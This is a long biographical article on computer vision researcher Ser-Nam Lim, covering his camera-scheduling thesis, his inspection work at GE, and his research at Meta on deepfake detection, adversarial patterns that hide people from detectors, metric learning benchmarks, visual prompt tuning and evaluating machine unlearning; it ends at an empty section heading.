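# Ser-Nam Lim: a career in computer vision at GE, Meta and the University of Central Florida

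## Who is Ser-Nam Lim, and what did he do before joining Facebook?

Ser-Nam Lim is a computer vision researcher and an associate professor of computer science at the University of Central Florida (UCF). He earned his doctorate at the University of Maryland, worked for about ten years at GE Research, General Electric's central laboratory, and managed AI research teams at Facebook (later Meta) from 2018 to 2023. The online bibliography entry *Ser-Nam Lim* lists at least 190 of his papers from 2003 to 2025, but it includes preprints, so some work is counted twice.

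Computer vision is the field that builds programs to extract information from images and video. A digital image is a grid of numbers, with nothing to mark which numbers belong to a person and which to the wall behind. For decades researchers worked on this problem mostly with geometry, statistics and hand-written rules. Most now use neural networks, which are long calculations with many adjustable numbers called weights. To train a network, a program runs it on examples whose answers people already know, such as labeled photographs. The program measures how far each output is from the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of rounds, the network can often label pictures that were not among the examples.

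Lim started out before neural networks became dominant in computer vision. His thesis uses geometry, probability and scheduling, while some of the papers he wrote at GE ten years later involve training neural networks.

### Timeline and conflicts in the record

| Date | Place | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Undated | National University of Singapore | Bachelor's degree in computer science, probably also a master's |
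| Until 2006 | University of Maryland, College Park | Doctorate, probably also a master's |
| Undated, probably between 2006 and 2008 | Cognex, Natick, Massachusetts | Unknown |
| About ten years, until about 2018 | GE Research, Niskayuna, New York | Research scientist, then laboratory manager, then senior principal and director |
| Undated, probably 2017 or 2018 | Avitas Systems, Boston | Unknown |
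| 2018 to 2023 | Facebook, later Meta | Manager of AI research teams |
| From autumn 2023 | University of Central Florida | Associate professor |

Lim almost certainly received his doctorate in 2006. His thesis, *Sensor, Motion and Temporal Planning*, has that year on its title page, and the University of Maryland's repository files it under 31 May 2006. The fullest short biography of Lim, on UCF's artificial intelligence site, gives 2005, but it is weaker evidence than the thesis because it dates from about the time he joined UCF, some 17 years later.

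It is less clear where Lim earned his master's degree. The text of *Ser Nam Lim*, his profile on the UCF computer science department's site, places it in Singapore, but the list of degrees below places it in Maryland. UCF's engineering college lists two master's degrees, one from each university. He most likely earned both, which would explain the discrepancy, but all of these profiles come from his current employer, and neither university's own record of a master's has turned up to confirm it.

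The bibliography entry lists Cognex, which makes vision systems for factories, and Avitas among Lim's affiliations, without dates. UCF's biographies leave out both. Other records are consistent with a stay at Cognex of up to two years after his doctorate. He spent ten years at GE before starting at Facebook in 2018, so he joined GE in about 2008. The patent *Smart Task-Driven Video Collection*, by Lim, Mittal and Davis (2011), filed on 3 January 2007, gives Lim an address in Massachusetts, where Cognex has its offices. The bibliography also has no paper by him from 2008, which would fit a job in industry, though a single blank year is weak evidence.

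### The thesis: which camera should point where, and when

Lim wrote his thesis under Larry S. Davis, a computer science professor at Maryland, on a problem in video surveillance. A fixed camera with a wide view can follow people across a car park, but at too low a resolution to identify their faces. A pan-tilt-zoom camera, which swivels and magnifies, can capture a face but loses the rest of the scene. People also walk in front of one another, so a camera may turn to its target just as somebody else blocks the view.

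Lim approached the problem through three kinds of planning. Sensor planning means deciding where to install cameras, which existing ones to use, and how to steer those that move. He used "motion planning" to mean predicting people's paths from their recent movements, though in robotics the term means finding a clear path for a robot. Temporal planning means working out windows of time, either in the future, such as the seconds during which a person will be in clear view, or in the past, such as the period in which somebody left a bag.

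He built a system for each part of this. One uses two cameras, mounted one above the other, to separate people from the background by comparing matching points in the two views. A shadow on the floor darkens both views alike, while a person in front of the floor does not, so shadows and changes of light no longer cause false detections. Another system picks the best pair of cameras for counting people in a crowd. A third finds abandoned packages even when pedestrians pass in front of them, so an operator can go back to the footage from when a package first appeared.

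The largest part of the thesis, two of its five technical chapters, concerns what Lim calls task visibility intervals. *Constructing task visibility intervals for a surveillance system*, a conference paper from 2005, explains them as records of what to sense, when to sense it and how. In the thesis an interval has four parts:

(c, (T, o), [r, d], Valid(t))

Here c is a camera, T is a task, and o is the person or object the task applies to. The earliest start time is r, the deadline is d, and Valid(t) is the set of pan, tilt and zoom settings that would work at each moment t between them. Each task specifies how long the video must last, the direction from which the camera must view the subject, and the lowest acceptable resolution. For example, a task might require three seconds of a person's face, seen from the front and sharp enough for recognition. Lim, Mittal and Davis give other examples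 in *Task-Driven Video Collection*, including keeping a marked person in view after a package drop and filming two people together as they approach each other.

To build the intervals, the system first tracks everyone on the site with a fixed camera. The program extrapolates a straight path from each person's recent track and surrounds the predicted position with a circle that grows with time, because the prediction becomes less certain. It then calculates, for each camera, when one person's circle will pass in front of another's. In the remaining periods, when the view should be clear, the program goes through the possible pan and tilt angles, finds the lowest zoom that gives enough detail, and raises the zoom until the subject no longer fits in the frame. Every setting between the two limits goes into Valid(t). In a test on car-park video, Lim predicted the movement of a man on a curved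 path from 100 frames of tracking, and the predictions were accurate enough over the 60 or more frames that the system needed.

Suppose a camera will have a clear view of Anna from second 10 to second 18, and her task takes 5 seconds. Filming can start from second 10 to second 13. The same camera will have a clear view of Ben from second 12 to second 19, and his task takes 4 seconds, so his filming can start from second 12 to second 15. The two clear views overlap from second 12 to second 18, which is 6 seconds, long enough for the longer task. If some pan, tilt and zoom setting suits both people during that time, the camera can start between seconds 12 and 13 and complete both tasks in one shot. Lim calls the result a multiple task visibility interval. Testing every combination of n intervals would take 2ⁿ checks, so he sorts the start and end times and goes through them once, merging intervals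 as they overlap.

The next step is scheduling, because a camera cannot film everything on its list. Lim found that the problem is manageable for a single camera if every window for starting a task is shorter than the shortest task, because any workable schedule must then follow the order in which the windows open. In the example, both windows last 3 seconds and the shortest task takes 4, so the condition holds. Lim's own illustration has four intervals in that order, covering tasks 1 and 2, tasks 2 and 3, tasks 3 and 4, and tasks 5 and 6. The program works backwards from the end, keeping for each interval the continuation that covers the most distinct tasks. It selects the first, third and fourth intervals and skips the second, whose tasks the others already cover.

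With many cameras, no known method finds the best schedule in reasonable time, and Lim compared two approximations. The greedy method repeatedly takes the interval that adds the most uncovered tasks. The other, a "branch and bound" method, schedules one camera after another and takes account of what the remaining cameras could still cover. For each he derived a limit on how many times more tasks a perfect schedule could cover. The greedy limit is 2 + kλμ, where k is the number of cameras, μ is the busiest camera's share of the scheduled tasks and λ reflects how unevenly tasks bunch together on a camera. For the second method the limit is

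αᵏ / (αᵏ − (α − 1)ᵏ), with α = 1 + kμ(1 + u),

where u compares the tasks that other cameras could cover with those the camera has taken on. Let one camera carry half the tasks and set λ and u to 1. With ten cameras the greedy limit is then 7, and with a hundred it is 52. The limit for the second method stays near 1.6 in both cases.

Those are worst cases, and the difference was far smaller in simulation. Lim placed 20 to 80 virtual cameras and 100 to 200 moving objects in an area 200 metres square, and the branch and bound method covered 13.55 to 33.78 percent more tasks than the greedy one. It was also slower, and Lim considered the greedy method the better choice for real-time systems. The simulated objects all moved in straight lines at constant speed, as the prediction step assumes, so the results help compare the schedulers but give little evidence of how the system handles people who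 change direction. The physical prototype had four cameras, one of them fixed for tracking, and showed that the parts could run together, but the claim about large networks is based on the derivations and simulations.

Siemens was an industrial partner in part of the work. Lim held internships at Siemens Corporate Research in Princeton, where his co-author Anurag Mittal worked. Siemens owns the US patent by Lim and colleagues, granted on 14 June 2011.

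### From surveillance to inspection at GE Research

According to UCF, Lim started at GE Research as a research scientist, then managed the Computer Vision Lab and finished as a senior principal and director. No source gives the dates of these promotions. GE (2015) described the lab's work as unusually close to commercial use, with projects to detect distracted pilots and help doctors improve their body language.

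Lim's publications shifted from studying people to inspecting machines. His titles from 2009 to 2011 in the *Ser-Nam Lim* entry include one on discovering social networks and one on recognising group activity in crowds. From 2013 on, industrial inspection predominates, beginning with a paper on aligning a photograph of a smooth object with its computer-aided design model. GE made jet engines, turbines and mining equipment, in which an undetected fault is expensive or dangerous. Lim is one of four inventors on a patent application, *Method and System for Detecting a Damaged Component of a Machine* (Guan, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2015), which concerns finding damage while the machine is running.

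The clearest example of this work is a system that detects missing teeth on mining shovels, described in *Tooth Guard* (Lim, Soares and Zhou, 2016). A rope shovel digs ore with a bucket edged with steel teeth. If a tooth breaks off, a truck may carry it with the ore to the crusher, which then jams. The system uses a camera mounted on the shovel. Because the bucket always passes through the same range of positions, the program can find the stored reference picture that best matches the live frame and use it to estimate roughly where the line of teeth should be. It then aligns the teeth with those in a recent earlier frame and subtracts one image from the other. It slides a template of a tooth across the difference image to score each position, and fits the whole row of teeth to the scores, allowing for small changes in size and angle. If the measurement for a single tooth passes a set threshold,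 the program reports that tooth as missing.

None of those steps involves training a neural network. The method depends on a camera position and a bucket movement that engineers know in advance, and a new model of shovel would presumably need new reference pictures. The mining periodical CIM Magazine describes another firm's detector that does use neural networks, along with a thermal camera that needs no lamp. Lim and his co-authors tested their detector on video from an iron ore mine and in a two-month trial of an installed unit, and judged it highly reliable. GE applied for a patent on the idea on 5 April 2016 and received it on 6 February 2018, according to the patent record for *System and method for detecting missing tooth in mining shovel* by Lim, Zhou and Soares (2018).

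A second paper from the same conference, *Multiscale Fully Convolutional Network with Application to Industrial Inspection* (Bian, Lim and Zhou, 2016), does involve training. It addresses segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel in an image to a category, such as damaged or sound. A convolutional network passes small filters over an image and condenses it into a coarser map, in which one cell may stand for many of the original pixels. Cells that are too large can hide a fine crack, while cells that are too small give the network little surrounding context. The best size depends on the problem and usually has to be found by trial and error. The three researchers trained several networks at different scales and combined their outputs.

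The design also suits factory inspection projects, where pictures of defects are rare at the start and more arrive later. Engineers can train another network on the new pictures and add it to the combination without starting again. Bian and his co-authors tried the method on an aircraft engine part.

### Planning views with reinforcement learning

The third GE project, like the thesis, is about where to point a camera, but here the object is stationary. The task is to choose the fewest positions from which a drone can photograph the entire surface of an object such as a wind turbine, given a 3D model of the object and a few hundred candidate positions. This is a form of the set cover problem from computer science. The usual greedy solution repeatedly picks the position that adds the most new surface. Theorists have shown that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee a better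 result on set cover problems in general.

Kaba, Uzunbas and Lim (2016), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to the View Planning Problem*, a paper that appeared at a leading vision conference in 2017, looked for an advantage in the geometry of real objects. They noticed that the greedy method leaves small scattered patches uncovered, and then spends its last few cameras on those scraps. Their remedy is a different score for a covered region X:

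f(X) = A(X) / L(X)^λ

A is the area covered so far and L is the length of its boundary. With λ = 0, the boundary has no effect and the score is the ordinary greedy one. With λ = 1, a ragged boundary lowers the score, so the program selects compact regions that leave fewer scraps. Keeping λ above zero throughout also gives poor results, because the program then selects too conservatively and uses too many views. The program has to switch between the two values at the right moments.

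They used reinforcement learning to make the choice, in which a program tries out actions and receives rewards instead of correct answers. At each step the program chose λ = 0 or λ = 1, and it lost one point for every additional camera. A small neural network with 200 hidden units learned to estimate how many more cameras each choice would lead to. Training ran for 100,000 attempts per object.

Kaba and colleagues tested three learning algorithms on 20 models, including a mountain range, the Statue of Liberty and an engine block. The best of the three needed fewer cameras than the greedy method on every model:

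| Object | Candidate positions | Greedy method | Best learning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine block | 289 | 50 | 48 |
| Wind turbine | 264 | 34 | 32 |
| Bench | 321 | 30 | 26 |
| Ape figure | 312 | 22 | 17 |
| Duck figure | 343 | 9 | 8 |

Across all 20 models, the total falls from 459 cameras to 410, or about 11 percent. The gain is consistent but modest, and a little smaller than the paper's discussion suggests. The discussion gives an average saving of 4 views on the twelve models that required complete coverage, but the paper's own results for those models average 2.6. On the duck, a crude rule that alternates between the two values of λ needed 7 cameras and beat the trained program, which had misjudged the best starting view. The authors write that with enough exploration and training their method will do at least as well as the greedy one, but the duck result shows that 100,000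 attempts may not be enough to find the best solution. The network also has to be retrained from the start for each new object, because its input has one entry for each candidate position on a particular object.

### Avitas and CORE3D

GE was then setting up a business closely related to planning camera positions for drones. On 13 June 2017, GE (2017) announced Avitas Systems, which would sell inspection by robots, data analysis and AI to the oil and gas, transport and energy industries. Automation World reported that its drones could examine a flare stack, the chimney that burns off waste gas at a refinery, while it was still operating. Human inspectors have to wait days for the stack to cool. Avitas engineers worked closely with GE's laboratory in Niskayuna, on a team that included computer vision specialists. Lim's affiliation with Avitas fits that arrangement, though his role there is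 not on record. If he joined after the launch, he must have done so in his last year or so before Facebook.

Late in his time at GE, Lim was also responsible for a government contract under CORE3D (Creation of Operationally Realistic 3D Environment), a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The programme aimed to build software that automatically turns satellite photographs into accurate 3D models of places, for use in planning military, humanitarian and intelligence missions. Specialists took weeks to make such models by hand. IARPA's *Creation of Operationally Realistic 3D Environment (CORE3D)* lists General Electric as one of four prime contractors, and UCF lists Lim as principal investigator, the researcher who leads the contracted work.

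IARPA reports that the resulting software could model an area to within 2.5 metres, counting vertical and horizontal error together, from as few as ten satellite images. It took about two hours to model two square kilometres of flat land. These results are for the whole programme, and it is unclear how much GE contributed to them. CORE3D began in November 2017 and ran for three years. Lim moved to Facebook in 2018, so he could not have led GE's part for much more than a year.

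## What did he work on at Facebook and Meta?

Much of Lim's work as a manager at Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, supported platform integrity, the effort to find and limit harmful, false or manipulated content. An undated speaker biography on the AI World site lists him as a research scientist manager in Facebook's Applied Machine Learning group. His team of scientists and engineers developed programs to interpret users' images and videos so that Facebook could protect the people on its platform.

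UCF adds that he managed several teams, in language as well as vision. His last projects there seem to have dealt with recommending content to users and with search engines that combine computer vision with large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. UCF does not say which Meta products used this work. The only hint in Lim's publications comes from two 2023 titles in the *Ser-Nam Lim* bibliography, which appear to concern keeping a large image search engine running while engineers replace its underlying model.

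### How a social network checks posts

In *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020), Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues draw on their experience at Facebook to describe the usual process for moderating posts. Lim did not co-write the paper. Programs called classifiers inspect posts as they arrive, and users can also report them. If a classifier is very confident that a post breaks the rules, the network may remove it at once. Less certain cases go to trained reviewers, and the network may show the post to fewer people until they decide. Factual claims go to outside fact-checkers. Because a harmful post that slips through can do serious damage, engineers set the classifiers to flag too much rather than too little and leave the final decision to people.

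The right decision often depends on context. A photograph of a bloody body would probably break the rules, for example, but one of a birth might not. People who want to post forbidden material also learn how the network catches them and change their methods. Lim's papers from these years repeatedly address such evasion.

### Deployed systems and published papers

UCF credits Lim's work with results in live systems for detecting misinformation at Meta, but does not name the systems. Meta described several such systems while he was there. Its *Using AI to detect COVID-19 misinformation and exploitative content* (2020) introduces SimSearchNet, a neural network that recognises near-copies of images that fact-checkers have already rated false. It ran as part of a matching system that checked every image uploaded to Facebook and Instagram, billions a day. Matching copies saves fact-checkers a lot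 of work. In April 2020, Facebook put warning labels on about 50 million pieces of COVID-19 content based on some 7,500 fact-checking articles. Lim was not among the fifteen employees who signed the post.

Six months later, Meta's *Here's how we're using AI to help detect misinformation* (2020) announced an improved SimSearchNet, a tool called ObjectDNA and a deepfake detector, without naming any staff. No Meta source found so far links Lim by name to a deployed system. This is weak evidence that he had no part in such systems, because Meta attributes SimSearchNet to several years of work by people across the company.

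ObjectDNA is the system closest to his published research. It compares the main objects in two pictures and ignores the backgrounds, so it can recognise an object that somebody has cut out and pasted into a new scene. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Object Embedding for Spliced Image Retrieval*, a paper Lim co-wrote, take much the same approach to finding the original photographs behind a composite. Their program finds the objects in each picture and converts each object into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The distance between two pictures is then the distance between their two most similar objects:

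D = min ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²

Here xᵢ is the embedding of an object in one picture and yⱼ the embedding of an object in the other. A single shared object is enough for a match. Chen and colleagues estimated that the embeddings for 100 million pictures, with eight objects in each, would fit in the memory of one server. The only evidence linking this method to ObjectDNA is that the two are similar. Meta wrote that ObjectDNA came from research published in 2020, whereas Chen and colleagues first released their paper in 2019 and presented it at a conference in 2021.

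Lim's part in the published research is easier to trace, but it is still hard to tell how much of each paper was his. The bibliography has 28 entries for 2021 alone, including preprints, far more than one person could lead. His name usually comes last on the papers discussed here, the customary place for a senior researcher who supervised the work. Most of his co-authors on them were at universities, and Facebook paid for some of the university research.

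### Detecting face swaps from people's mannerisms

A deepfake is an image, video or recording generated or altered by AI to show something that did not happen. In one common type, the face swap, a program replaces a person's face in a video with somebody else's. Many detectors in 2020 looked for small flaws that the swap leaves in the pixels, but resizing or recompressing a video can hide them. *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Appearance and Behavior* (Agarwal, El-Gaaly and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that looks for a mismatch between the face and the way it moves. One of the test videos puts Tom Cruise's face on the comedian Bill Hader, but the expressions and head movements are still Hader's.

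The method works on four-second clips of 100 frames. An existing face recognition network turns the face in each frame into 4,096 numbers, which the program averages over the clip. A second network represents the head position and expression in each frame as 256 numbers. The researchers trained a third network, Behavior-Net, to condense the movements over the 100 frames into 512 numbers. They trained it on more than a million recordings of 5,994 people so that clips of the same person produced similar numbers and clips of different people produced dissimilar ones.

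To check a new clip, the program compares its face and its behaviour with a library of genuine videos. Call the person with the most similar face F, the person with the most similar behaviour B, and the similarity of the best face match c. The program accepts the clip as real only if

F = B and c ≥ 0.86,

where 1 would be a perfect match. It labels every other clip fake. Agarwal and colleagues tested this rule on five collections of videos:

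| Collection | Real clips identified | Fake clips identified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| World leaders | 99.6% | 95.8% | 97.7% |
| FaceForensics++ | 99.2% | 98.7% | 98.9% |
| Google and Jigsaw | 93.1% | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| Deepfake Detection Challenge preview | 93.1% | 71.7% | 82.4% |
| Celeb-DF | 97.6% | 99.4% | 98.5% |
| Mean of the five | 96.5% | 91.8% | 94.2% |

The weak result was on fakes from the preview of a contest that Facebook helped to organise. In many of them, the swap had hardly changed the face, so the face and behaviour both still matched the original person.

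The two best results, on FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF, probably overstate how well the method works. For both, the researchers put the first half of each genuine video in the library and tested on the second half. Two halves of one video usually share a setting, and the researchers' own analysis found that people behave differently in different settings. Recompressing the test videos also lowered accuracy more than the researchers suggest when they call the results almost identical. Accuracy fell from 98.5 to 93.3 percent on Celeb-DF, though the loss was under two points on three other collections.

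The method also needs genuine footage of the person. Accuracy on the world leaders was 65.4 percent with two reference clips per person and 92.2 percent with 30. That much footage is easy to find for a politician but not for most Facebook users. If somebody is missing from the library, the rule would presumably label even a genuine video of them fake. The method is therefore better suited to protecting well-known people than to screening every upload. The authors also expected it to struggle with videos in which only the mouth has been changed, because nearly all the behaviour in them is authentic.

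Meta's deployed detector used a different design, a set of eight neural networks trained on videos from the contest's collection of 100,000. The problem proved hard in the contest, where the winning program was right less than two-thirds of the time, according to Fortune (2021).

Detectors still do much worse on fakes in circulation than on research collections. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on material that circulated online in 2024. The leading open-source video detectors scored 50 percent lower than on older test collections, on a standard measure of how well a program separates real from fake. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts.

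Lim continued to work on manipulated media after the 2020 paper. His later papers include *Joint Audio-Visual Deepfake Detection* (2021) and one on locating the altered parts of an image (2022).

### Patterns that hide people from cameras

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a trained model give a wrong result. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at a conference in 2020, tested whether a printed pattern could stop a program from detecting the person carrying or wearing it. Larry Davis, a co-author, had supervised Lim's thesis on using cameras to track people.

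Programs that find objects are harder to fool than programs that only label a picture. A detector considers hundreds or thousands of overlapping boxes around a person, and the attack fails if the detector finds a person in even one of them. The researchers used photographs of people to train patterns that lowered the scores of all these boxes together. They first tested the patterns digitally, by pasting them onto people in photographs. The table gives results for a pattern trained against YOLOv2, a widely used detector. The results are average precision scores out of 100, which are higher when a detector finds more people and raises fewer false alarms.

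| Detector | No pattern | Plain grey patch | Trained pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 63.6 | 48.0 | 10.7 |
| YOLOv3 | 81.6 | 65.6 | 18.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 82.2 | 50.0 | 21.5 |

The grey patch shows how much of the drop comes just from covering part of the body. The trained pattern caused a much larger drop, even for two detectors that were not used to train it.

Physical tests were less successful. The researchers took 630 photographs with posters, at 15 places and from two distances, and every pattern was less effective in print. The YOLOv2 pattern worked poorly when held upside down as a control, which suggests that it exploits something specific the detector has learned and that not just any busy texture would do. To find out why the printed patterns were weaker, the researchers also dressed printed photographs of people in small paper patterns, like paper dolls. They concluded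 that the main cause was camera effects such as pixelation and compression.

Finally, the researchers printed the patterns on clothes and photographed a wearer at ten places. Sweatshirts with the YOLOv2 pattern hid the wearer completely from YOLOv2 in about half the pictures, but worked much less well against other detectors. There were only about 40 photographs for each design, so the true rate could be well above or below a half. The study showed that such clothing could work in 2019, but was far from dependable, especially for someone who didn't know which detector was in use.

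### Testing claims of progress in metric learning

Behavior-Net depends on metric learning, which means training a network to convert items into embeddings so that similar items end up close together and dissimilar ones far apart. The technique is useful for image search, and for recognising people who were not in the training data. Much of the research concerns the loss, the formula that tells the network how wrong it is. One classic example, the triplet loss, compares an image with one of the same class and one of a different class:

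loss = max(0, d₁ − d₂ + m)

Here d₁ is the distance to the image of the same class, d₂ is the distance to the other image, and m is the margin by which d₂ should exceed d₁. Suppose m is 0.1, d₁ is 0.50 and d₂ is 0.55. The image of the same class is closer, but by less than the margin, so the loss is 0.05 and training continues to widen the gap between the two distances. The contrastive loss, also from 2006, instead penalises matching pairs that are too far apart and mismatched pairs that are too close.

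Later papers reported that newer losses were much better, often more than doubling the accuracy of the contrastive loss. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) found that many comparisons were unfair because researchers had changed other things along with the loss. One widely cited paper used a stronger network than its competitors. That matters because two common networks scored 41.1 and 51.1 percent on a standard set of bird photographs before any metric learning. Other papers used longer embeddings or better ways of varying the training pictures.

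In most papers, researchers also chose their settings and when to stop training by looking at results on the test data, which is like letting students revise from the exam paper. The usual measures of accuracy were also weak. The most common one checks only whether the closest match is right, so a search that returns one correct picture followed by nine wrong ones gets a perfect score.

Poor implementations had also made the old losses look worse than they were. A 2016 paper used only a small fraction of the available pairs and triplets, and set the triplet margin at 1 when the best value is usually near 0.1. Later researchers kept quoting its low scores instead of rerunning the old methods.

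Musgrave and colleagues reran the contrastive and triplet losses and a dozen newer methods on the same network. They gave every method 50 rounds of automatic tuning, kept the test data out of the tuning, and averaged ten training runs. The table shows how often the closest match was right when they combined the embeddings of four trained models:

| Test pictures | Contrastive loss (2006) | Triplet loss (2006) | Best newer method |
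|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1% | 64.2% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 81.8% | 79.1% | 85.5% |
| Products | 73.1% | 72.7% | 76.2% |

No newer method beat the contrastive loss on the bird dataset. On the other two datasets, the best newer method improved on it by 4 to 5 percent in relative terms, whereas many papers had claimed over 100 percent. Reported gains over the triplet loss had approached 50 percent, but the measured gains were 5 to 8 percent.

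The paper describes the trend from 2006 to 2019 as roughly flat, which is slightly too harsh. On its preferred measure, a stricter one that also counts the matches after the closest one, the best newer method on cars was the multi-similarity loss. It beat the contrastive loss by about 13 percent and the triplet loss by about 22 percent. Agarwal and colleagues had used the multi-similarity loss to train Behavior-Net. On birds, however, it did slightly worse than the contrastive loss, so it was not better in general.

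The experiments covered loss functions and one technique for choosing training pairs, but not more elaborate schemes that add extra networks or train several models together. Lim and his co-authors suspected that claims for other recent methods were also inflated. This is plausible given how widespread the flaws were, but they did not test it.

Lim took part in similar checks on domain adaptation, the problem of getting a model trained on one kind of picture to work on another. They include *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation: A Reality Check* (2021) and *Benchmarking Validation Methods for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022). The machine unlearning paper he later co-wrote also tests whether methods do what their inventors claim.

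### Visual Prompt Tuning

UCF lists *Visual Prompt Tuning* (Jia, Tang and colleagues, 2022), a paper on adapting large vision models, first among his works. It is probably one of his most cited papers, though UCF gives only a total of more than 17,000 citations for all of them. The usual way to adapt a model to a new task, such as telling bird species apart, is to retrain all its weights, which means storing a full copy for every task. *Visual Prompt Tuning* left the original weights unchanged. It used transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them as a sequence. The researchers added a few extra items, called prompts, to that sequence and trained only the prompts and a small final layer. In a model with 86 million weights, 50 prompts at each of its 12 layers add about 460,000 numbers, or 0.53 percent. The method beat full retraining on 20 of 24 tasks. Storing the results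 for all 24 took 1.18 times the space of the original model, compared with 24 times for full retraining. Most of the tasks had only 1,000 training pictures, which favours methods that adjust few numbers, but the advantage also held on larger sets. Researchers were still working on the technique three years later, in papers such as *Revisit Visual Prompt Tuning* (2025) and *Attention to the Burstiness in Visual Prompt Tuning!* (2025).

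## What was his part in the research on testing machine unlearning?

Lim was one of six researchers who wrote *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (2022), a paper on how to check whether a trained model has lost the influence of deleted data. He joined the project late. The first two versions, from January and February 2022, list only Shashwat Goel, Ameya Prabhu and Ponnurangam Kumaraguru. The version of 22 February 2023 has a new title and adds Amartya Sanyal, Philip Torr and Lim, who is listed under Meta AI. A note credits Goel and Prabhu with equal contributions, but the paper does not specify what Lim or the others did. Its main test and two baseline methods were already in the three-author versions, so they probably did not begin with him.

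The acknowledgements list a grant to Prabhu from Facebook, Lim's employer at the time. *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues, 2023), which Prabhu co-wrote without Lim, lists the same grant number as a Meta AI grant. Lim may have been Prabhu's contact at the company, but that is a guess.

Goel was then a student at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, India, where Kumaraguru is a professor of computer science. He later began a doctorate in Tübingen, Germany. Prabhu was a doctoral student at Oxford under Torr, a professor who leads a computer vision group there, and later became a postdoctoral researcher in Tübingen. Sanyal, who studies privacy and reliability in machine learning, became an assistant professor at the University of Copenhagen.

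### Other work with Prabhu and Torr

Lim's other papers with Prabhu and Torr concern continual learning, in which a model keeps training as new data arrives. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, where training on new pictures overwrites what the model learned from old ones. Two of these papers, both from 2023, question how researchers measured progress, much as *A Metric Learning Reality Check* had done for metric learning.

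Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, argued that most studies limited the wrong resource. Those studies let a method keep only a few old pictures but put no limit on its training time. In practice, computing costs much more than storage. Keeping one large test collection on Google's cloud cost about six cents a month, while a single training run on it cost about $100. The researchers had in mind services such as Instagram, where a program has to check new posts for misinformation or hate speech without the delay of a long training run.

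They therefore let every method keep all the old data but capped how much training it could do at each step. In one setting, 60,000 new pictures arrived at each of 20 steps, and a method could process 600,000 pictures per step, at most half of those stored. After more than 1,500 GPU hours, none of the established methods had beaten a simple baseline that picks stored pictures at random. The baseline's lead grew as the cap was lowered.

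The second paper, *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), examines a common score called online accuracy, the share of the next few incoming pictures that a model labels correctly. The researchers wrote a "blind" program that ignores the pictures and repeats the last label it was given. On a stream of landmark photographs with 10,788 possible labels, it was right 50 percent of the time, against 0.01 percent for random guessing, presumably because people often upload several photographs of the same place in a row.

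A neural network can exploit the same pattern. The researchers built one that trained only on the latest pictures, and it reached about 80 percent online accuracy on the landmarks while scoring only 5 percent on a test of what it had retained. They proposed testing on a picture slightly further ahead:

aₜ = 1 if fₜ(xₜ₊₁₊ₛ) = yₜ₊₁₊ₛ, and 0 otherwise

Here fₜ is the model at step t, x is a picture and y is its correct label. S is the number of pictures skipped, set to the smallest gap at which the blind program does no better than chance, which was 256 pictures for the landmarks. On this measure the overfitted network lost about 70 percentage points, and methods that retained old information did best.

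Hammoud and colleagues also cite the unlearning paper for the finding that catastrophic forgetting, which continual learning tries to prevent, can be used to remove data from a model.

### Why unlearning is hard to check

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Someone may demand it under a privacy law such as the EU's GDPR, or engineers may discover that some training examples were corrupt. The examples to be removed are called the deletion set. Exact unlearning removes all their influence, usually by retraining the model without them. Because retraining a large model takes a lot of computation, researchers have developed inexact methods, which remove most of the influence with less computation.

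Checking that a model has forgotten a training example is harder than checking that a file has been deleted. Each example slightly changes a great many weights, so there is no single place to look. The model's answers can also be misleading. Suppose a photograph of a cat is in the deletion set. If the model still labels it "cat" after unlearning, it may have retained something about that photograph, or it may just have learned what cats look like from thousands of others. If it labels the photograph "truck", the unlearning method may have trained it to get that picture wrong, which is different from never having trained on it.

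The best comparison for an unlearned model is a model retrained without the deletion set. People use inexact methods in practice to avoid retraining, but researchers can retrain small models in experiments. Goel and colleagues listed criteria that a good evaluation should meet and found that no existing evaluation met them all.

### The Interclass Confusion test

Their solution was to plant false information that a model could hardly pick up from the rest of its training data. One example uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes:

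1. Take 2,000 cats and 2,000 dogs from the training pictures and swap their labels.
2. Train a model on the whole collection, including the 4,000 wrong labels.
3. Apply an unlearning method, with those 4,000 pictures as the deletion set.
4. Count how often the resulting model still confuses the two animals.

The count is

confusion = (cats labelled "dog") + (dogs labelled "cat").

The researchers take this measurement twice. On the 4,000 swapped pictures, it measures memorisation, which is what the model retains about the individual examples in the deletion set. On pictures the model has never seen, it measures property generalisation, which is how the deletion set affects the model's behaviour on new examples.

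Even a model that never saw the wrong labels will make some mistakes, because cats and dogs look alike in small pictures. The retrained model shows how many to expect. Suppose it confuses 500 of the 4,000 pictures, while a model that has been through unlearning confuses 1,300. The extra 800 mistakes suggest that the false labels still have an effect. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

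The test is adversarial because the tester alters the training data to make removal difficult. It is also a "black-box" test, which requires only the model's answers, not its weights. Because the tester has to swap the labels before training, the test can assess an unlearning method but not a finished model that somebody else has trained. A Facebook user, for example, could not use it to check whether the company had really removed a photograph.

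The number of mislabelled pictures is also large. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures of each animal, so 40 percent of the cats and dogs have the wrong label. That resembles a serious labelling error more than one person's request for deletion, and a method could handle one of these cases well and the other badly.

### Two simple methods and two experiments

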